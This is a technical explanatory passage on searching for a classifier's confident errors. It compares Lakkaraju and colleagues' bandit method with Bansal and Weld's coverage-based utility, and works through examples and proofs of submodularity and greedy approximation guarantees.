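To test the method, Lakkaraju and colleagues needed classifiers with blind spots, so they created them by choosing the training data.

| Dataset | Task | Critical class | Mismatch between training and test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: 10,000 sentences from film reviews | positive or negative | positive | training data lacks some kinds of negative sentence |
| Subjectivity: 10,000 sentences from film reviews and plot summaries | subjective or objective | objective | training data lacks some kinds of subjective sentence |
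| Amazon reviews | positive or negative | positive | training on electronics, testing on books |
| Images: 25,000 photographs | cat or dog | cat | all training dogs are black, and no training cats are |

The white dogs that the classifier labels "cat" come from the last dataset. Unlike the others, the Amazon dataset had nothing removed from it. Its errors come from ordinary differences between how people write about electronics and how they write about books.

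Lakkaraju and colleagues did not release their code or data, so Bansal and Weld had to rebuild the datasets for their own experiments. For the two sets of film sentences, they trained a decision tree, a classifier that sorts inputs by a series of simple questions. They then randomly picked a final branch that held mostly negative (or subjective) sentences and deleted every training sentence in it.

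The classifiers in the main experiments were decision trees too. For texts, their features were the words in each text. For photographs, the features recorded which small patches of similar pixels were present, which Lakkaraju and colleagues extracted with an existing Google neural network. The confidence threshold for the search pool was 0.65.

The query budget was 20% of the pool, and the results for UUB are averages over 100 runs because the algorithm draws inputs at random. This is a large budget, equal to 1,000 labels for a pool of 5,000 and 200,000 labels for a company with a million confident answers to check.

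### Did the groups collect the errors?

A bandit search can only do better than picking groups at random if some groups contain a higher proportion of errors than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured this with entropy, a number that is high when the errors are spread evenly over the groups and low when a few groups contain most of them. If $p_i$ is the share of all unknown unknowns that fall in group $i$, the entropy is

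$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

With 40 errors in four groups, an even split of 10 each gives an entropy of 2. A split of 28, 6, 4 and 2 gives 1.32, which is 34% lower.

Lakkaraju and colleagues compared their groups with those from k-means, a standard method that assigns each input to the nearest of $k$ centres. They ran k-means on the features alone, on the confidence alone, and on the confidence first and then the features. Their method had the lowest entropy on all four datasets. K-means on the features alone or the confidence alone did much worse, so both kinds of information seem to help.

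However, entropy is an imperfect measure of how well a grouping suits a bandit search. A single group containing the whole pool has an entropy of zero, the best possible score, but gives the searcher nothing to choose between. A very large group also collects many errors because of its size. The comparisons are therefore fair only if the groupings have similar numbers and sizes of groups. The proportion of errors within each group would be a more direct measure, because it determines how often a query there succeeds.

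### How the bandit search performed

Lakkaraju and colleagues next ran several bandit algorithms on the same groups and compared their regret. Because a group's error rate changes as the searcher draws from it, they measured regret against a policy that always queries the group with the highest expected utility at each step. The baselines included random choice, a greedy rule, ordinary UCB, a version of UCB for slowly changing rewards, sliding-window UCB, and discounted UCB with $\beta$ at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

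UUB had the lowest regret on the image, sentiment and subjectivity datasets. Discounted UCB with $\beta$ at 0.5 did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that the performance of discounted UCB depends on $\beta$, and a user with a new classifier would have no easy way to choose its value. Ordinary UCB and the version for slowly changing rewards both had higher regret than UUB and discounted UCB on the images.

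The Amazon result weakens the case for guided search more than the small difference suggests. With $\beta$ at 0.5, discounted UCB discounts past rewards so heavily that together they count as at most two observations. A group's uncertainty bonus grows by 41% with each query to another group. If there are five or more groups, the one that has gone longest without a query always has the highest score, whatever the earlier answers were, so the algorithm visits the groups in turn. On the one dataset with a natural mismatch, taking turns was therefore probably at least as good as learning from the answers, perhaps because the groups had similar error rates or because the differences were hard to detect.

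The setup of the other three datasets favoured the method. Removing a group of similar inputs from the training data makes errors likely to cluster among such inputs, as the search assumes. These experiments show that the algorithm can exploit clusters when they exist, but they don't show how strongly an ordinary classifier's errors cluster.

Regret is also less informative than a count of the errors found. If 5% of the inputs in every group are errors, every policy has a regret close to zero because no group is a much better choice than another, yet each policy needs about 20 labels to find one error.

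Lakkaraju and colleagues then compared the complete method, which combines grouping and the bandit, with simpler ways of choosing inputs from the whole pool: random sampling, least-confident-first, and the two rules that select inputs far from the training data. The complete method had the lowest regret on all four datasets. They also tested it with other kinds of classifier, including logistic regression on the images and a neural network with five hidden layers on the Amazon reviews, and concluded that it works under a range of conditions.

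### White chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs

In the image experiment, Lakkaraju and colleagues followed three of the groups and used the patches of pixels in their patterns to identify them as white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. The classifier had labelled all of these photographs "cat" with high confidence.

The algorithm rarely queried the white cats. The training data included white cats, so the classifier was usually right about them, and a few queries were enough to lower the group's average. The algorithm often queried the brown dogs, which were missing from the training data.

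White chihuahuas were missing from the training data too, and the algorithm queried them often at first but rarely later. Lakkaraju and colleagues explain that this group contained fewer unknown unknowns than the brown dogs and that the search had already found all of them. Further queries to the group would have wasted labels.

The patterns are also useful after the search, because they give the user at least a first description of what the errors have in common. The user would otherwise have to work this out from, say, a list of 50 misclassified photographs. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that a system's designers could withhold the classifier's answer whenever a new input fits a pattern with many known errors. This would also withhold some correct answers, since inputs that share features and confidence may not all be misclassified. Designers who can retrain the classifier can use the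 discovered errors as training examples, which improved performance in a preliminary experiment.

Another photograph of a white chihuahua is of little use to designers who already know about the white chihuahuas, but under the count-based utility it still earns 0.8 points, the same as the first. Lakkaraju and colleagues raise this issue at the end of their paper and suggest extending the method to cases where users want a variety of errors, or where errors of a known type lose value as more are found, for instance once the engineers have heard about the problem.

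## Rewarding coverage instead of counting errors

In 2018, a year after Lakkaraju and colleagues published their bandit search, Bansal and Weld proposed a utility function that gives much less credit for finding a second misclassified white chihuahua than for finding the first. What a user learns about a classifier from one error depends on the errors already found, so the function scores the whole set of discovered errors instead of adding up a fixed reward for each.

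### Three objections to counting

Suppose a classifier has two blind spots and two searchers each find seven errors. One searcher's errors all come from a small part of one blind spot, while the other's are spread across both. Before labeling costs, the count-based utility gives each searcher seven points, though the second has learned far more about the classifier.

Bansal and Weld use this kind of case to raise three objections to counting errors. A near-copy of a known error counts as much as an error in a new blind spot. The count doesn't reflect whether the errors show how far a blind spot extends. An isolated error also counts as much as an error on an input that resembles many others.

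A bandit search is more likely to find near-copies of the same error because it keeps returning to the group with the highest proportion of errors. In Bansal and Weld's version of the cat-and-dog test, the training data had no black cats, and the costly mistake was to call a cat a dog. The first five errors the bandit policy found were mostly mackerel tabbies (striped cats) near a cage.

Software engineers who test neural networks also object to counting errors. They distinguish a failure, which is a single wrong answer, from a fault, which causes one or more failures. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) estimates the number of faults by grouping similar failures and counting the groups. *DeepGD* (2023) and *CAFD* (2026) both adopt this method, and both call it "highly misleading" to compare test methods by their failures alone. The estimate depends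 on how the failures are grouped and assumes that each group has its own cause.

The same issue arises with AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) measures how many different tasks an agent fails at least once, separately from how quickly a test finds errors. Going back to a point within a conversation and trying different user replies revealed more new failing tasks than repeating whole conversations from the start, which revealed fewer and fewer.

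Counting errors is still the right choice for some users. An insurer that can reverse every wrongly rejected claim it finds gains as much from reversing the fiftieth as the first, even if all fifty have the same cause. The objections to counting apply to users who want to learn about errors they haven't found.

### A reward for covering the pool

The coverage-based utility is

$$U_M(Q, y_Q) = \sum_{x \in D_{test}} c_{M,x} \cdot \max_{q \in S}\ \text{sim}(x, q),$$

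where $S$ is the set of unknown unknowns found so far. The sum runs over every input in the search pool, including those the searcher hasn't queried. For each input $x$, the formula takes the similarity to the nearest discovered error, a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by the classifier's confidence in its answer for $x$. If the searcher has found no errors, the utility is zero.

Bansal and Weld call the similarity term the degree to which the discovered errors "explain" $x$, and write it as a probability. The term measures only how close $x$ is to the nearest discovered error, not whether a user has understood anything. Ten errors at the same distance from $x$ therefore give the same value as one.

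The idea of rewarding coverage comes from research on where to place sensors, where a second thermometer beside the first adds little information. The mathematics goes back further, to *Location of Bank Accounts to Optimize Float* (Cornuejols, Fisher and Nemhauser, 1977), which considers a company that pays clients in many cities and wants its cheques to clear slowly so that it keeps its money longer. The company can pay each client from whichever account has the longest clearing time, just as only the most similar error counts for each input in the pool. A second account with much the same clearing times as the first is almost worthless.

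In this example of how the rewards work, a classifier labels all ten inputs in a pool wrongly, each with a confidence of 0.9. Six inputs belong to group A, three to group B and one to group C. Each input has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.8 to the others in its group and 0 to inputs in other groups.

| Found so far | Next find | What changes | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | first error in A | one input rises from 0 to 1, five from 0 to 0.8 | 0.9 × 5.0 = 4.50 |
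| one in A | second error in A | one input rises from 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| one in A | first error in B | one input rises from 0 to 1, two from 0 to 0.8 | 0.9 × 2.6 = 2.34 |
| one in A, one in B | the error in C | one input rises from 0 to 1 | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90 |

Three errors from group A score 4.50 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 4.86, while one error from each group scores 7.74. The count-based utility gives both sets three points. Finding all ten errors would score 9, so three well-chosen labels achieve 86% of the maximum score.

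The example addresses two of the objections. A near-copy gets a reward of 0.18, while an error in a new group gets at least 0.90. The first error found in the largest group gets five times as much as the isolated error in C.

The answer to the objection about a blind spot's extent is weaker. Suppose the six inputs in A form a row, and similarity falls by a factor of 0.8 with each step along it. Finding the first two inputs scores 3.93, and finding the second and fifth scores 4.68, so spreading out helps here. But finding the two ends scores only 4.39, the same as finding the two neighbours in the middle, even though only the ends would show a user how far the blind spot reaches. The utility is higher for errors that are typical of the inputs around them, even if other errors would better mark out the region.

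### The weight given to confidence

Bansal and Weld weight each input by the classifier's confidence, to encourage searches in regions where confidence is highest. The effect is small because, with a threshold of 0.65, confidence in the pool ranges from 0.65 to 1, so one input's weight is at most about one and a half times another's. By comparison, the number of close neighbours can easily vary a hundredfold.

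The weight also applies to the inputs being explained, not specifically to the error that explains them. Maurer and Bennette consider this a flaw because the aim was to find highly confident errors. For example, if an error has a similarity of 0.8 to each of its five neighbours, it scores 4.46 when its own confidence is 0.66 and theirs is 0.95, but only 3.79 when its own confidence is 0.99 and theirs is 0.70.

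Maurer and Bennette also found that the coverage-based utility depends heavily on the number of errors found. On all four of Bansal and Weld's datasets, least-confident-first found more errors and so consistently earned more utility than the search designed to maximise it. They therefore proposed a utility that rewards the confidence of the error itself.

This result is consistent with the ten-input example, where both sets contained three errors. If one search finds many more errors than another, its errors may be close to most of the pool even if they were chosen without regard to variety. Coverage separates good sets from bad ones most clearly when the sets are small and about the same size.

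### How far one error reaches

The formula needs a measure of similarity, and Bansal and Weld used

$$\text{sim}(x, s) = e^{-d(x,s)/\sigma}.$$

Here $d(x,s)$ is the straight-line distance between the features of $x$ and those of the error $s$, and $\sigma$ is a positive number that controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The similarity is 1 at distance zero, 0.80 at $0.22\sigma$, 0.37 at $\sigma$ and 0.14 at $2\sigma$.

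$\sigma$ determines how close two inputs must be to count as near-copies. In the ten-input example, suppose inputs in the same group are 1 apart and inputs in different groups are 10 apart.

| $\sigma$ | First find in A | Second find in A | First find in B, after one in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 4.5 | 4.89 | 0.18 | 2.05 |
| 50 | 8.26 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

When $\sigma$ is very small, an error explains almost nothing but itself. Each find then adds roughly its own confidence to the utility, which is nearly the same as counting errors. When $\sigma$ is very large, every error explains almost the whole pool, so the first find adds 92% of the available 9 points and the searcher has little reason to continue. Only the middle value rewards a search for new groups in the way Bansal and Weld intended.

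A user of a new classifier doesn't know how far apart its blind spots are, so has no obvious way to pick this middle value of $\sigma$. Bansal and Weld's paper doesn't give the value they used or a rule for choosing one. The choice also affects comparisons between searches, because a small $\sigma$ tends to favor searches that find many errors, while a moderate $\sigma$ tends to favor those that find varied errors.

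Bansal and Weld call their function gaussian and say they chose it so that an error covers only a small neighbourhood. A true gaussian, such as $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, squares the distance and has a shorter tail. At a distance of $3\sigma$ it is 0.01, while their function is 0.05.

That difference can add up in a large pool. Suppose an error has 50 close neighbours with a similarity of 0.8 and 4,000 distant ones with a similarity of 0.05. Before the similarities are multiplied by confidence, the close neighbours contribute 40 and the distant ones 200. If this error is the first one found, most of its reward comes from the distant neighbours.

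### Why each further error adds less

The coverage-based utility is monotone, meaning that another query never lowers it. It is also submodular, meaning that a query adds no more to a larger set than to any smaller set it contains. In the example, the second input from A adds 0.18 if the searcher already has an error from A, and 4.50 if not.

To prove both, write $m_S(x)$ for the similarity between $x$ and the nearest error in $S$, with $m_S(x) = 0$ if $S$ is empty. Now add a new error $s$. If $s$ is closer to $x$ than any earlier error, the coverage of $x$ rises from $m_S(x)$ to $\text{sim}(x,s)$. Otherwise it stays the same. The gain from the new error is therefore

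$$\Delta(s \mid S) = \sum_{x \in D_{test}} c_{M,x} \cdot \max\big(0,\ \text{sim}(x,s) - m_S(x)\big).$$

No term in this sum is negative, and if the classifier's answer on the queried point turns out to be correct, $S$ doesn't change and the gain is zero. In either case the utility can't fall, so it is monotone.

For submodularity, compare a small set of errors $S$ with a larger set $T$ that contains all of $S$. The nearest error in $T$ is at least as close to $x$ as the nearest error in $S$, because every error in $S$ is also available in $T$. So $m_T(x) \ge m_S(x)$, which leaves less room for improvement:

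$$\max\big(0,\ \text{sim}(x,s) - m_T(x)\big) \le \max\big(0,\ \text{sim}(x,s) - m_S(x)\big).$$

Multiplying both sides by the confidence and summing over the pool gives $\Delta(s \mid T) \le \Delta(s \mid S)$. A correct answer adds zero to either set, so the inequality holds for every query.

The proof works for any similarity between 0 and 1 and any fixed, non-negative weights. It therefore holds for every value of $\sigma$, and a user could replace confidence with another such weight without losing either property. Count-based utility meets the definition with equality, since each error adds the same amount to every set.

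Diminishing returns also make this utility a poor fit for a bandit search. The reward from a group falls as the searcher finds errors in it, even if the proportion of errors among the remaining inputs stays the same. Bansal and Weld add that total regret is a poor way to compare searches here, because every search would have the same regret after querying the whole pool. It is more useful to compare how much utility each search has gained when the budget runs out.

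### Why the best set is hard to find

Even when every error in the pool is known, choosing the best $B$ of them is NP-hard in general, like choosing the patterns in the bandit search. In the ten-input example with $B = 3$, the best choice is one error from each group.

Bansal and Weld's one-line proof refers to set cover, the problem of covering every point with as few subsets as possible. Their fixed budget better fits a closely related problem, maximum coverage, where the goal is to choose the $k$ subsets that together contain the most points. Feige's *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* describes both problems as NP-hard.

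Any maximum coverage problem can be turned into a search for the best errors. Each point becomes an input that the classifier gets right, and each subset becomes an input that it gets wrong, all with the same confidence. The similarity between an error and a correctly classified input is 1 if the error's subset contains the input's point and 0 otherwise. Different errors have a similarity of 0.

Each chosen error then adds the same fixed amount to the reward by covering itself, so the best $k$ errors are the ones that cover the most points. A fast method that always found them would also solve maximum coverage. The argument also works with $e^{-d/\sigma}$, because in a space with enough dimensions the inputs can be nearly the same distance from each other, with each error slightly closer to the points it covers than to the rest.

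The obvious shortcut is to choose errors greedily, first taking the one with the largest gain, then the one with the largest gain given the first, and so on. In the ten-input example, this selects one error each from A, B and C, which is the best set of three.

Greedy choice can also miss the best pair of errors. Suppose error P covers ten inputs, error Q covers ten others, and error R covers five of P's, five of Q's and one more. Each covered input is worth one point. Greedy choice takes R first for 11 points. Adding P or Q then brings the total to 16, but P and Q together would have scored 20.

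### The 63% guarantee

A classical theorem limits how badly greedy choice can do. If a utility is monotone and submodular and starts from zero, then a greedy choice of $B$ items always earns at least

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{B}\Big)^{B}$$

of what the best $B$ items would earn. The share is 75% for two items, 70% for three and 65% for ten. It never drops below $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, however large $B$ is. In the example with P, Q and R, greedy choice earned 80%.

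Scarlett (2024), in *CS5275 Lecture 5*, gives a short proof based on how much of the remaining gap in utility each step closes. Let $U^*$ be the utility of the best set of $B$ errors and $U_i$ the utility after $i$ greedy choices, so the gap is $U^* - U_i$.

Because the utility is monotone, adding all $B$ errors of the best set to the current set would raise the utility from $U_i$ to at least $U^*$. If they were added one after another, their gains would total at least $U^* - U_i$. By submodularity, each error would raise the utility by at least as much if it were added first, so their separate gains also total at least $U^* - U_i$. At least one of the $B$ errors therefore has a gain of $(U^* - U_i)/B$ or more.

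Greedy choice takes the largest gain available, so it does at least as well as that:

$$U^* - U_{i+1} \le \Big(1 - \frac{1}{B}\Big)(U^* - U_i).$$

The gap starts at $U^*$, and each step multiplies it by at most $1 - 1/B$. After $B$ steps it is at most $(1 - 1/B)^B U^*$, which is never more than $U^*/e$, or about 37% of $U^*$.

In the ten-input example, the best set of three is worth 7.74, so the first greedy choice must add at least a third of that, or 2.58. It adds 4.50, which leaves a gap of 3.24. The second choice must add at least a third of that gap, or 1.08, and the first error in B adds 2.34.

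Scarlett's notes also cover a greedy search that can choose more items than the set it is compared with. After $\ell$ greedy choices, its reward is at least $1 - e^{-\ell/B}$ times that of the best $B$ items. Choosing $2B$ items guarantees 86% of that reward, and choosing $5B$ guarantees 99.3%.

Feige proved in 1998 that no fast method for maximum coverage can guarantee more than $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the optimum unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Scarlett says that whether 63% is good enough depends on the application, since a guarantee of 63% coverage looks poor if full coverage was possible, but reaching 630,000 people with an advertisement instead of a million seems pretty good. Greedy choice often does much better than its guarantee.

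All of this applies only to a searcher who already knows where the errors are. At each step, greedy choice compares the candidates' true gains, and a candidate's true gain is zero if the classifier labelled it correctly. A real searcher learns whether it did only after querying the candidate. In the worst case, the classifier labelled every queried candidate correctly and the search gains no utility, so no positive fraction of the best possible utility is guaranteed. Bansal and Weld say the same of their own search, which must rely on estimates of where the errors are.

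They use greedy choice with full knowledge as a benchmark for real searches and call it a "tractable upper bound". The name is a little too strong, because the best set can score higher than the greedy one, so a lucky search could in principle beat the benchmark. If a search reaches 60% of the benchmark's utility, the theorem guarantees only about 38% of the utility possible with the same number of queries.

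### Does an error explain its neighbours?

The proofs take the utility as given. A high score means that a user understands the classifier only if the user can learn from a discovered error how the classifier behaves on nearby inputs, which Bansal and Weld call their main assumption.

The sum includes every input in the pool, whether or not the classifier got it wrong. Suppose only one of the six inputs in A is an error, while all three in B are. The error in A still earns 4.50 and the first error in B still earns 2.34, so even the benchmark searcher, who knows all the labels, would start with A. A user who then concluded that the classifier fails on inputs like those in A would be wrong about five of the six.

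In the earlier example of fur patches, a single white dog would "explain" all the white patches, though nearly all of them came from cats. Summing only over errors would fix this, but the searcher would need the labels of the whole pool. The searcher could instead weight each input by its estimated chance of being an error. These estimates change with every answer, however, and the proof of submodularity assumed fixed weights.

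People also generalise badly from groups of errors that look alike. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a model that detects objects in photographs. Two slice discovery programs, of the kind Olesen and colleagues used on chest X-rays, supplied groups of photographs. Fifteen people looked at these groups and described where they thought the model failed, for example on stop signs in snow. The researchers then checked the descriptions on new photographs that matched them.

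People's descriptions were more likely to be correct when they saw the programs' groups than when they saw a random selection of errors, so similarity did help. But Johnson and colleagues found no significant link between how many photographs in a group fitted a description and whether the description was correct. For example, most of the errors in a group can show snow even if the model handles most snowy photographs well. Different people also often gave different descriptions of the same group.

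The study had only 15 participants, so it could have missed a modest link. It also tested a different task. Its participants saw up to 20 photographs at once, while a coverage-based search may find just one error in a region, which is, if anything, a weaker basis for a general conclusion.

### Correct answers and supporting evidence

Correct answers add nothing to this utility, although they help show where a blind spot ends. Bansal and Weld acknowledge this at the end of their paper and leave it for future work.

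In the ten-input example, the utility gives little reward for learning whether an error is isolated. Suppose a searcher has found one error in A and then queries the other five inputs. The utility stays at 4.50 if the classifier is right on all five, which shows that the error was an isolated accident, and rises to 5.40 if it is wrong on all five, which shows that it fails on the whole group. Which of these is true is probably the most important thing to know about A, yet the difference in utility is only 0.90. Finding the first error in B adds 2.34, so a search that follows the utility would usually move to B instead of checking A further.

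*ProbeLLM* (2026), a later search for language-model errors, gives some credit for such checks. It defines a failure mode as a recurring pattern of failures with a common cause. Its utility function rewards finding many different failure modes and collecting enough examples to support each one. The second and third errors in A would then have some value as evidence that the first wasn't an accident. But the user has to decide how many examples are enough, and labels used to confirm one pattern can't be used to find another.

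Some repetition is therefore useful. Bansal and Weld are right that the sixth error in a known blind spot usually adds little, but their utility function gives almost no credit even for the second if it is close to the first. Bennette and colleagues say coverage is meant to discourage a search from sampling one area with many errors and ignoring the rest, which doesn't require the reward to drop so soon.

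### The pool, future use and harm

Group A is worth more than group C because more of the pool belongs to it. This makes sense only if the pool resembles the inputs that the classifier will receive in use. If it instead receives three inputs like those in A for every six like those in B, the rewards should be swapped, with 2.34 for the first error in A and 4.50 for the first in B. A hospital that builds its pool from last winter's scans may give errors on flu patients a lot of weight and errors on summer patients very little. Copies of one image in the pool have the same effect, since an error near them is credited for every copy.

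Few studies of test input selection examine what happens when the data changes. Of the 26 papers that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, 23 relied mainly on the original test data, only two looked at natural changes in the inputs, and none looked at changes in how common each class is.

Zhang and colleagues then ran their own comparison of 15 selection methods on images, text and Android apps. They found no clear change in the methods' performance under different kinds of shift. This is mildly reassuring, but they put the changed inputs into the pool from which the methods selected. The study therefore covers pools that differ from the training data, as is usual in a search for unknown unknowns, but not later inputs that differ from the pool.

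The same study gives some support for variety in estimating a model's accuracy, since methods that encourage diverse test inputs estimated it better than methods designed for that purpose. However, the diversity-based methods spread out all the inputs they select, while coverage-based utility gives credit only for errors, and even a varied set of errors can't show how often the classifier is right.

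How often an error occurs doesn't measure how much harm it does, even with a perfect forecast of future inputs. If the errors in A send harmless letters to the wrong folder and the one in C misses a cancer, most users would want to know about C first. Serious diseases tend to be rare, so a reward for common errors could often steer medical users away from the more harmful ones.

The mathematics allows for a correction. Give each input a fixed number $h_x$ for the harm that a wrong answer would do, and use

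$$\sum_{x \in D_{test}} h_x \cdot c_{M,x} \cdot \max_{q \in S}\ \text{sim}(x,q).$$

The utility remains monotone and submodular because the new weights are fixed and nonnegative. If an error on C would do 20 times as much harm as one on A, finding it earns 18 points, and the first error in A still earns 4.50. But someone has to set $h_x$ before seeing the true label. The classifier has given every input in the pool the same label, so the user would have to judge from the features which mistakes would be dangerous. A hospital might use a patient's age or symptoms. A user with only a folder of photographs would probably have to give every input the same weight.

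## Greedy search when the errors are not known in advance

The coverage-based utility scores errors that the searcher has already found, so it can't pick the next query by itself. An input that the classifier labelled correctly adds no utility, however many neighbours it has. The search that Bansal and Weld built on this utility therefore estimates how likely each input is to be an error, and chooses queries using both that likelihood and the coverage an error there would add.

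### One query at a time

For every input it hasn't yet queried, the search works out how much the utility would rise if that input turned out to be an error. It multiplies this gain by the estimated chance of an error, queries the input with the largest product, and uses the answer to revise its estimates. In symbols, the next query is

$$q' = \underset{q \in D_{test} \setminus Q}{\arg\max}\ \phi_t(q) \cdot \Delta(q \mid S),$$

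where $\phi_t(q)$ is the estimated chance that $q$ is an error after $t$ answers, and $\Delta(q \mid S)$ is the rise in utility if it is one. A correct answer adds nothing, so the product is the expected gain.

The estimates come from groups of similar inputs, as in the bandit search. Before the first query, k-means divides the pool by confidence and then by features. An answer about one input changes the estimate for every other input in its group:

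$$\phi_t(x) = \frac{\lambda \cdot \phi_0(x) + \text{errors found in the group of } x}{\lambda + \text{queries made in the group of } x}.$$

Here $\phi_0(x)$ is the prior, the searcher's estimate before any query, and $\lambda$ sets how many queries the prior is worth. Suppose the prior is 0.3 and the first query in the group finds an error. The estimate rises to 1.3/2 = 0.65 with $\lambda = 1$, to 4/11 = 0.36 with $\lambda = 10$, and to 0.94 with $\lambda = 0.1$. Bansal and Weld don't give the value of $\lambda$ they used.

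In the ten-input example, the classifier is wrong about every input, but now the searcher doesn't know that. The priors are 0.3 for the six inputs in group A, 0.5 for the three in B and 0.9 for the one in C, with $\lambda = 1$. The table gives the expected gain from each group before each query.

| Query | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 × 4.50 = 1.35 | 0.5 × 2.34 = 1.17 | 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81 | A |
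| 2 | 0.65 × 0.18 = 0.117 | 1.17 | 0.81 | B |
| 3 | 0.117 | 0.75 × 0.18 = 0.135 | 0.81 | C |

The search starts with A because an error there would cover six inputs, even though A has the lowest chance of an error. The query finds an error, which more than doubles the estimated chance of finding another in A. But a second error there would add only 0.18, so the expected gain from querying A again is less than a tenth of what it was. The search moves on to B and then C. After three queries it has the best possible set of three errors, worth 7.74.

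After the first query, a search that only counted errors would rank the groups by their chance of error alone, with C at 0.9, A at 0.65 and B at 0.5. It would query the single input in C and then return to A. Each further error would raise A's estimate, so the search would query all of A before trying B. Its first three errors would be worth 5.58.

The bandit search UUB would do better than that because it begins by querying every group once. In this small example, it would find the same three errors as the greedy search. After that, the bandit returns to groups with many errors, while the greedy search looks for areas it hasn't covered.

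The printed algorithm multiplies the chance of an error by a gain that Bansal and Weld describe as already "expected". An implementation that follows this literally would count the chance twice. In the example, this would change the three starting values to 0.41, 0.59 and 0.73 and put C first instead of A. The version above counts the chance once, which fits the stated aim of picking the input with the highest expected reward.

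### Where the first estimates come from

Bansal and Weld tried two priors. Greedy-uniform gives every input the same chance of being an error. Greedy-conf takes its prior from the classifier's confidence, presumably as one minus the confidence, which is how Maurer and Bennette start their search. An answer with a confidence of 0.65 would then have a prior of 0.35, and one with a confidence of 0.99 would have a prior of 0.01.

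Greedy-conf earned more utility than Greedy-uniform on all four datasets, so confidence helped predict errors even among answers above the threshold. This goes against Lakkaraju and colleagues' view that confidence is typically uninformative there. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, though. Bansal and Weld describe the uniform prior as "fixed", and if that means Greedy-uniform never revised its estimates, Greedy-conf also had the advantage of learning from the answers.

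The confidence prior partly conflicts with the purpose of the search. The utility gives slightly more weight to areas where the classifier is very confident, but the prior favors less confident areas much more strongly. At the start, an input with a confidence of 0.99 needs 35 times the coverage of an input at 0.65 to be queried first. Greedy-conf therefore starts with less confident answers, much as least-confident-first does, and queries the most confident ones early only if they lie in very dense parts of the pool.

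The prior soon loses its influence within a group, at least when $\lambda$ is small. With $\lambda = 1$, after ten queries that find four errors, an input with a prior of 0.35 has an estimate of 0.40 and one with a prior of 0.05 has an estimate of 0.37. Queries can therefore quickly correct a misleading prior for a group of very confident answers, but the search must first have some reason to query that group.

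### Large groups without errors

Group size strongly affects this search, which can use many labels on a large group that contains no errors. Suppose the classifier had been right about all six inputs in A. The first query there would lower A's estimate from 0.3 to 0.15 and its expected gain to 0.675. The search would move to B and C and find an error in each. The expected gain from a second error in B would then be only 0.135, so the search would return to A and query the other five inputs one after another. Before the last of these queries, A's expected gain would still be 0.225, because an error there would earn 3.60 points just for "explaining" the five correct answers.

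In a real pool the groups can be far larger. Suppose one group has 1,000 similar inputs and another has 20, an error in either would cover its whole group about equally well, and every prior is 0.35. The large group starts with 50 times the expected gain. With $\lambda = 1$, it takes 49 correct answers in a row in the large group to make the two expected gains equal. With $\lambda = 10$, it takes 490. Continuing to search the large group is sensible if an error there would affect 1,000 future inputs, but a searcher with 100 labels could use half of them on one part of the pool that has no errors.

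### What happens to the 63% guarantee

The 63% guarantee doesn't apply to a searcher who has to guess where the errors are. A guarantee might still hold for the average over all the ways the errors could be arranged.

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, worked out when such an average guarantee holds. In one of their examples, a person places sensors one at a time, any of which may be broken, and sees whether each one works before choosing the next location. A search for confident errors has the same form, with an error corresponding to a working sensor and a correct answer to a broken one.

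Write $\psi$ for the queries and answers so far, and $\Delta(q \mid \psi)$ for the expected gain from querying $q$ next. A utility is adaptive submodular if

$$\Delta(q \mid \psi) \ge \Delta(q \mid \psi')$$

whenever $\psi'$ contains everything in $\psi$ and possibly more. In words, further answers never raise the expected gain from a query. Ordinary submodularity compares gains in a world where the searcher knows everything. The adaptive version also takes in what the searcher learns along the way, so it depends on the probabilities as well as on the utility.

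Golovin and Krause proved that if this condition holds and no query has a negative expected gain, the average total gain of greedy search is at least $1 - 1/e$ times that of the best policy with the same number of queries. A policy is any rule for choosing the next query from the answers so far, including rules that plan many steps ahead.

The guarantee weakens gradually if the search is inexact. A search that always picks a query with at least half the largest expected gain still earns at least 39% of the best policy's average. Moderately wrong estimates of the gain would therefore do limited damage, provided the condition behind the guarantee held.

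It does hold for coverage when each input has a fixed chance of being an error, independent of the others. An answer about one input then doesn't change the chances for the rest, and the coverage that an error would add cannot grow as the searcher finds more errors. The expected coverage gained by checking an input is the product of these two quantities, so it cannot grow either.

But independence also removes the main reason for a guided search, because no answer would help to locate the remaining errors. Golovin and Krause mention a related result for sensors that fail independently: fixing all the locations in advance can achieve at least 63% of what the best step-by-step policy achieves, so reacting to answers has limited value in that setting.

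The condition can fail when inputs share an error rate. Suppose the inputs in a group are completely unlike one another, each has a confidence of 0.9, and there are equal odds that all of them are errors or none is. The first query has an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If it finds an error, the searcher knows that the rest are errors too, so the expected gain of the next query doubles to 0.9.

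Bansal and Weld's update formula has a similar but milder effect. For any positive $\lambda$ and any prior below 1, finding an error raises the estimate for the rest of the group. With $\lambda = 1$ and a prior of 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.75. If the group's inputs are far enough apart that one error hardly covers the others, the expected gain rises by half.

Group A avoided this because its inputs are so alike. Its estimate about doubled, while the coverage left to gain fell by a factor of 25. With six inputs and these estimates, any similarity above about 0.16 would have stopped the next gain from rising. The condition is most likely to fail where errors share a cause but look different to the searcher, as a filter might miss sarcasm in reviews of books, kettles and hotels.

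### What a one-step search misses

The loss of the guarantee matters in practice because greedy search can do poorly. It scores a query only by the error it might find now, and does not account for how much the answer would help with later queries.

Suppose a pool contains 200 isolated inputs and the budget is 100 queries. Half of the inputs each have an independent 11% chance of being an error. The other half are linked, with a 10% chance that all of them are errors and a 90% chance that all are correct. Greedy search picks from the independent inputs every time, because 11% is higher than 10%, and finds 11 errors on average.

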